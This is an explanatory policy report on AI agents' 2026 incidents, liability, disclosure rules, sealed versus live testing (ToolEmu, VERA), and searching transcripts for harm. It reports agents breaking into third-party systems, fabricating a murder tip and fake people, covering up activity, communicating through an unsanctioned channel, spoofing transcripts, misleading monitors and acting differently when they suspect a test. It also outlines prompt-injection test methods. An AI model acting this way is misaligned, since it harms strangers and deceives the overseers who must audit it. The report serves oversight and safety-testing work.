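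The same difficulty arises with the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. If an agent is its user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit held for Comet, Anthropic arguably accessed the victims' computers. But the federal law also requires intent, and the testers believed the agents were offline. A flaw in a victim's system would not have given the agents permission to enter, though the victim might have to answer to its own customers for poor security.

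### When the roles belong to different people

If a private user had sent the tip through OpenClaw with a commercial model, the user could have said that the task had nothing to do with the police. The makers of OpenClaw could have said that they gave away a general tool, and the model's developer could have said that it had no control over what the user connected. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* says the Perplexity ruling suggests that a developer isn't automatically responsible for an agent's activity, even when the developer's servers help direct it.

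MacCleery concludes that under current US law, probably no one would be liable if an attacker's hostile text (a prompt injection) led an agent to send away $500 in cryptocurrency. The attacker would be to blame but might be impossible to find. MacCleery proposes making the builders of agents liable for security failures and requiring logs that an owner can read.

It would be sensible to hold each party responsible for what it can control. A user chooses the accounts and the task, so should answer for giving an agent a mailbox and leaving it unattended. The software's maker chooses the default settings, including whether a message waits for approval. The model's developer is best placed to prevent conduct that no user asked for, such as inventing a witness. These responsibilities would overlap somewhat, but each party would have a reason to fix the part it controls.

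For ordinary purchases, companies already use contracts to decide who pays for agents' mistakes. Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, while American Express protects cardholders against some charges caused by an agent's error, according to NDTV Profit. Who pays for the same mistake may therefore depend on the shop and the card. Neither arrangement protects third parties harmed by an agent.

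### Must an agent disclose that it is an AI?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 50, so giving an agent away for free doesn't remove the duty. An agent that emails a stranger seems to fall within the rule, but it is less clear whether one that fills in a web form does.

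California's 2018 bot law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Neither purpose applied to the false murder tip or to the invented people who pressed a GitHub maintainer to accept malicious code during AISI's tests.

US consumer law might cover some of the remaining cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, such as a company's false claims about what its agent will do. But MacCleery points out that no federal rule requires an agent to meet a minimum security standard before it can access a bank account, or requires its maker to disclose which permissions it will request.

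Disclosure also solves only part of the problem. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, but the agent's attack still harmed the volunteer it named.

### What officials demanded after the 2026 incidents

On 10 August, members of Congress led by Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released its logs or said how often models used inside Anthropic had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. Anthropic had assured Congress that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, but Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

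Casar contrasted this with OpenAI, which had published a full technical report on its own incident and held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards. In the report, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May and that nobody had escalated it.

Anthropic answered some of Casar's questions in September, when it published the results of its replay experiments. Casar had also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and the January case showed that they were not.

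The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The federal government responded more sharply after the October disclosures. Geo.tv reports that Joe Gabriel Simonson, the FTC's director of public affairs, said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". It is unclear which legal duty he meant. In September, the heads of leading AI companies had signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump described as "morally binding".

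The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable, met Anthropic's representatives the day after hearing about the tip, and are working with the city's law department, according to FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. Anthropic told the police it had stopped the automated test and added safeguards for future ones.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip its agent had sent and another nine to tell the police, so a duty to report incidents immediately after discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days. To find the tip much sooner, Anthropic would have had to check what the agent was submitting during the test.

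## How can an agent be assessed before and after it goes online?

Before an agent goes online, developers can test it in a sealed copy of the services it will use. Once it is online, they can search records of its activity for harm. Both methods find faults, but neither can show that an agent is safe. A sealed test leaves out much of what makes the internet unpredictable, and a few hundred clean runs can't rule out a rare failure. Searches tend to find harm late, and only where somebody kept records and checked them.

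### Sealed tests and live-internet tests

In a sealed test, the agent emails invented people and makes payments with invented money, so its mistakes can't reach outsiders. A live-internet test is more realistic because the agent can reach real sites and people, but its mistakes can then affect people who never agreed to take part.

AISI gave its agents open internet access because capable human attackers would have it, and a test without it could underestimate how much a model would help them. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to tests against its dangers.

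Developers can also argue that models developed without live access will be less useful. Real websites change their layout, time out, show pop-ups and label buttons in odd ways. An agent that has practised only on copies will first meet some of these problems while working for a customer, so the mistakes might just move from the developer's tests to the customer's account. Cutting off live access also makes progress harder to measure, because a score on an offline version of a benchmark may not be comparable with other companies' scores on the live one.

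The main objection to live testing is that it puts people at risk who, unlike customers, did not choose to use an agent, such as the programmers AISI's agents tried to deceive. Testers also often remove the filters that protect the public from a released product, so an agent under test can be more dangerous than the one customers get.

Some designs fall between the two. Testers can save copies of real pages, set up their own websites, or recruit people who agree to deal with agents, as *Agents of Chaos* did. These designs recover some of the realism, though volunteers who know they are writing to an agent may treat it differently from people who don't.

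### How a sealed test works

In an early method called ToolEmu, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 make up what each tool would return, instead of building copies of the tools. If the agent called a bank-transfer tool, for example, GPT-4 wrote a plausible response. A separate evaluator, also a language model, judged whether the agent had risked causing harm. The researchers assembled 144 test cases, and human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in the real world. The method takes little work, because testers only need to describe a tool, but a model can make up results that the real tool would never return.

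*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that tests agents with working software. Each run starts with a fresh set of 12 containers, which are small isolated computing environments. These hold the agent, a gateway that records its tool calls, and services for email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search. The agent can use 72 tools.

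To decide what to test, VERA used a language model to sort the risks described in about 800 research papers into 124 kinds of harm, 77 methods of attack and 30 kinds of setting. These give 286,440 possible combinations, many of which make no sense. VERA sampled and filtered them down to 39,078 possible attack goals, and turned 1,600 of these into runnable test cases.

A case about stealing a password might run like this:

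1. A script puts an email containing a password in the agent's mailbox.
2. A second model, called the control agent, writes to the agent as its user. It begins with a legitimate task and gradually works towards the theft. If the agent refuses, the control agent rewords the request. It has up to ten turns.
3. In a harder version, the control agent can also change what the tools return, for instance by adding instructions to a search result.
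4. A program written for this case checks whether the theft happened. It looks first at the state of the services, then at the recorded tool calls. It relies on the agent's answer only if the answer itself could be the harm, such as one that reveals the password.

The order of evidence in the last step matters because an agent may claim it refused when it had already acted, or claim it complied when it changed nothing.

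Feng and colleagues ran each case with both kinds of attack and once with only the legitimate task. They tested four agent programs, using models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6:

| Agent program | Harm when the user attacks | Harm when tool results are hostile too | Legitimate task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% | 74.8% |
| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% | 69.1% |
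| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% | 58.0% |
| Average | 90.6% | 93.9% | 70.5% |

These rates are alarming for anyone whose agent takes requests from strangers. In every attack, the user was trying to cause harm and could adapt after each refusal, so the rates don't apply to an agent with an honest user.

OpenClaw looks safest, but it also completed the fewest legitimate tasks. The four programs rank in the same order in the first and last columns. OpenClaw may therefore have done less harm partly because it was worse at using its tools. If a developer made it better at finishing tasks, it might also do more harm.

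Feng and colleagues also subtract the last column's average from the first's and treat the 20-point difference as the effect of the control agent's persistence. The subtraction doesn't show this, since one figure measures harm and the other measures finished work. In the legitimate runs, VERA checked only whether the agent completed its task, so an agent that did so by breaking into someone else's system would have passed. VERA therefore tests resistance to attackers fairly thoroughly, but provides little evidence about agents that overstep on their own, as most of those in the 2026 incidents did.

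### Results apply only to the tools in the test

The same kind of attack can work well with one set of tools and badly with another. In VERA, attacks that relied on winning the agent's trust succeeded every time in communication and social media settings, but only 42.9 per cent of the time in customer-service software. Individual figures like these probably come from few runs, but Feng and colleagues sensibly attribute the difference to email threads and message histories, which give an attacker an identity and time to build trust that short transactions don't.

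An owner who adds a tool after the test creates untested combinations. Seventy-two tools make 2,556 possible pairs, and a 73rd adds 72 more. Most of the new pairs will be harmless, but a few may resemble the mailbox and browser that together let an agent open accounts. This supports Sharkey and colleagues' advice to audit an agent again whenever its affordances change.

### An agent may suspect a test

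An agent that suspects it is in a test may behave better than usual, or worse. Suppose it suspects a test in a share *s* of test runs. If it causes harm at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't, the testers will measure:

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 1 per cent of the others (*b* = 1 per cent). If it never misbehaves when suspicious, testers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of *b*. If it instead causes harm in 30 per cent of suspicious runs because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters, they will measure about 27 per cent.

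Both kinds of error could affect the tests run after the 2026 incidents. GPT-6 Astra often recognised AISI's simulations, and the models in Anthropic's simulated package attack did harm only after they had said their surroundings were simulated.

Testing on the live internet doesn't solve the problem. Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it published its malicious package, but Anthropic reports that it took the 2026 system date as proof that the environment was staged. It also failed to recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections. Perhaps its training had left it with an outdated picture of the world. If so, later dates will keep looking fake to models in ordinary use.

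A high *a* therefore matters after deployment too, because some customers' agents will wrongly conclude that they are being tested. Testers can try to estimate *a* and *b* separately by sorting runs by whether the agent mentioned a test in its reasoning, but some agents will suspect a test without writing it down.

### Nobody can script how strangers will react

VERA can simulate a persistent attacker because an attacker has a goal, and a program can check whether the attacker reached it. Ordinary recipients are harder to simulate because they ignore, misunderstand or forward messages, get angry, or reply with a question that puts the agent in a new situation.

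People's reactions shaped several of the incidents. When a charity turned down the AI Village agents' benefits tool, the agents took its polite reply as an endorsement and repeated it to other charities. When someone on GitHub publicly challenged a malicious change, AISI's agent covered up its earlier activity. A sealed test in which nobody replies to the agent would have missed both behaviors.

Testers can have a language model write replies to the agent's posts, but it will tend to write those that its instructions and training make likely, and its writing may reveal the simulation. Even a convincing reply simulates only the next step in an exchange. After the agent MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a matplotlib volunteer, strangers took the agent's side, a news site printed invented quotations and somebody launched a cryptocurrency. A test sealed off from the internet could have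 recorded the attack, but not the events that followed.

### Tests based on past incidents

Once an incident is public, developers can recreate it in a test, which is worthwhile because other models may still have the same fault. But Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It had never run a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. Its tests now include one, but it expects other gaps remain.

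The October disclosures revealed a different gap in testing. A recreated hacking exercise would not have caught Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing a memory of a murder scene, because that agent was filling in an ordinary form on a randomly chosen page.

VERA's developers didn't want to rely on a fixed list of dangers, so their system keeps reading new papers and revising its categories. It adds a category only when at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, so a danger must be fairly well known before VERA tests for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system could also read security bulletins, which would shorten the delay, but somebody would still have to discover the problem first.

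### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a harmful act. If its true rate of harmful runs were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Testers can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but they can't rule out lower rates. A rate of 1 per cent would produce 10,000 harmful sessions in a million.

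A convenient approximation is that *n* clean runs rule out rates above 3/*n*:

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful sessions per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The number of runs in the last row would be hard to complete with long tasks. If each run took 20 hours, about as long as the runs in Anthropic's break-ins, 1,000 copies of the agent working in parallel would need about 250 days to finish 300,000 runs.

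Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. If each run independently carried that risk, a tester who did 300 runs would have had only a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing any break-in, and would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are valid only if each run is an independent sample of real use and testers notice every harmful act. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the repeats add little information and the plausible rate is closer to the 9.5 per cent in the first row. If testers notice only half of the harmful acts, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a rate of about 2 per cent.

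Testers who know what they are looking for need far fewer runs. Mythos 5 overstepped in most of Anthropic's recreated hacking exercises, so a handful of runs would have been enough to reveal the fault. But those exercises were built to provoke failure, so testers can't use them to estimate how often the model would overstep in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's searches for what it had missed

Tests before release will miss rare failures, so developers also have to look for harm that has already happened. Anthropic's efforts in 2026 are the best-documented example. They took four rounds:

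| When | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| From 23 July | 141,006 runs of hacking exercises | Three incidents |
| August | A set of runs that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | The same four, and nothing as severe |
| By 9 October | Runs that used the web for other purposes | The false murder tip and other lesser cases |

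Anthropic began its first search on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It used AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

Anthropic's third search included training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. Software first checked the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent of the total, and Claude reviewed those.

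The review of flagged transcripts shows how hard it is to find rare events even with complete records. The four known incidents involved seven runs, but if Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check. A reviewer that flagged transcripts less readily would raise fewer false alarms but might miss real cases.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but weak check on the method. A search with a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident would still have found all four about 6 per cent of the time. The September result also did not rule out less serious harm, because Anthropic reported only that it had found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

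Anthropic took more than two months to find the false tip in its own records. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company then stopped the automated test that had produced it. The test could apparently have kept sending forms until then. A list of every form the agents had submitted to a public body might have revealed the tip sooner. A search for suspicious reasoning might not have, because the agent was simply making up an example.

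Developers can't count on the people affected to notice and report problems either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. In October, The Tribune reported that Anthropic was still reviewing transcripts from web-based tests, training and its staff's use of agents, and expected to report any further cases.

### When the transcript is not enough

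A search of transcripts works only if the transcripts are accurate and the reviewer reads them sceptically, and neither is certain. The Mythos 5 agent's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When METR investigated OpenAI's records after the break-in at Hugging Face, 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

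Network logs are a second source of evidence. If the agent can't edit them, they record what left a machine regardless of what the agent wrote about it. AISI discovered its incident from unusual network traffic, and only then looked at what the agents had been doing. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

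It is unclear whether anyone was looking at those logs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them, and whether staff at either company had seen unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered the second question when Casar first asked it in August. To prevent a repeat, the companies needed better equipment if nobody collected the logs, or clearer responsibility for acting on the traffic if somebody saw it and did nothing.

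### What outside reviewers can add

An outside reviewer can check whether a company's public account matches its private records. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other material, so METR could also assess what the company had removed from the public version. Companies have given METR different amounts of access for such reviews.

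The OpenAI investigation went further because METR worked at the company's offices for six days. METR took no payment, which removes one reason to please the company. noze reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The public could hardly have learned this from the victim, who could see only the intrusion.

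Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for cases the company didn't select. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident.

Outside review proved useful even before METR began investigating Anthropic. While assembling transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set that its own search had missed, and so discovered the January break-in.

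This arrangement is limited because METR sees only what a company agrees to show it and cannot read millions of transcripts in a few weeks. METR also runs its own evaluations. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of them had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Somebody else would have to check that finding for it to count as independent. Reviewers who hold confidential records also become targets. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March, though METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

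### Why incident records can't yet give a rate

Public records of incidents can reveal causes that no single company would notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier finding that breaches at three AI labs involved the same test supplier. A lab that knew only about its own breach might have fixed one faulty test, but with a shared record, all the supplier's customers could have checked theirs at once.

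Existing records are fairly thin. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, has an AI-generated summary that lists three affected organisations and dates the events from April to July, which leaves out the January case. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it could have. Near misses, such as a false tip caught by a spam filter, are easy to overlook in such a scheme, although they may have the same cause as a serious case.

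The entry doesn't state how many runs took place, so a reader can't calculate how often such break-ins happen. Even with a total, the answer depends heavily on which runs count:

- Anthropic's first search found 6 harmful runs among 141,006 that could have reached the internet, or 1 in 23,500.
- Its widest search covered 7 harmful runs among 481 million transcripts, or 1 in 69 million. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.
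- AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all with open access and a difficult target, or about 1 in 12.

None of these is wrong, but none measures the risk that a customer's agent will harm a stranger. To estimate that risk, a company would have to count the sessions in which agents could post, send or buy, and how many of those were harmful. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of incidents on X doesn't include the total number of such sessions either.

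A company should also publish how thoroughly it searched for incidents. If it reviewed a randomly chosen share *c* of its sessions, and its reviewers catch a share *d* of the incidents they read, the true number of incidents is roughly the number found divided by *c* × *d*. A company that found 4 incidents after reviewing 20 per cent of its sessions, with reviewers who catch 80 per cent, should estimate a total of 25. Without *c* and *d*, readers can't tell whether a low count reflects a safe agent or a careless search.

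Companies that search thoroughly for incidents tend to look worse than those that don't. The Next Web points out that legal reporting duties, such as the EU AI Act's for serious incidents, begin only when a company knows what happened, and that almost no other developer could have searched on the scale Anthropic did. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, but a company could also comply with that rule by never looking. Lawmakers could close this gap by also requiring developers to keep records of their agents' outward actions and search a random sample of them, which would take far less work than reading everything and would supply the missing totals.
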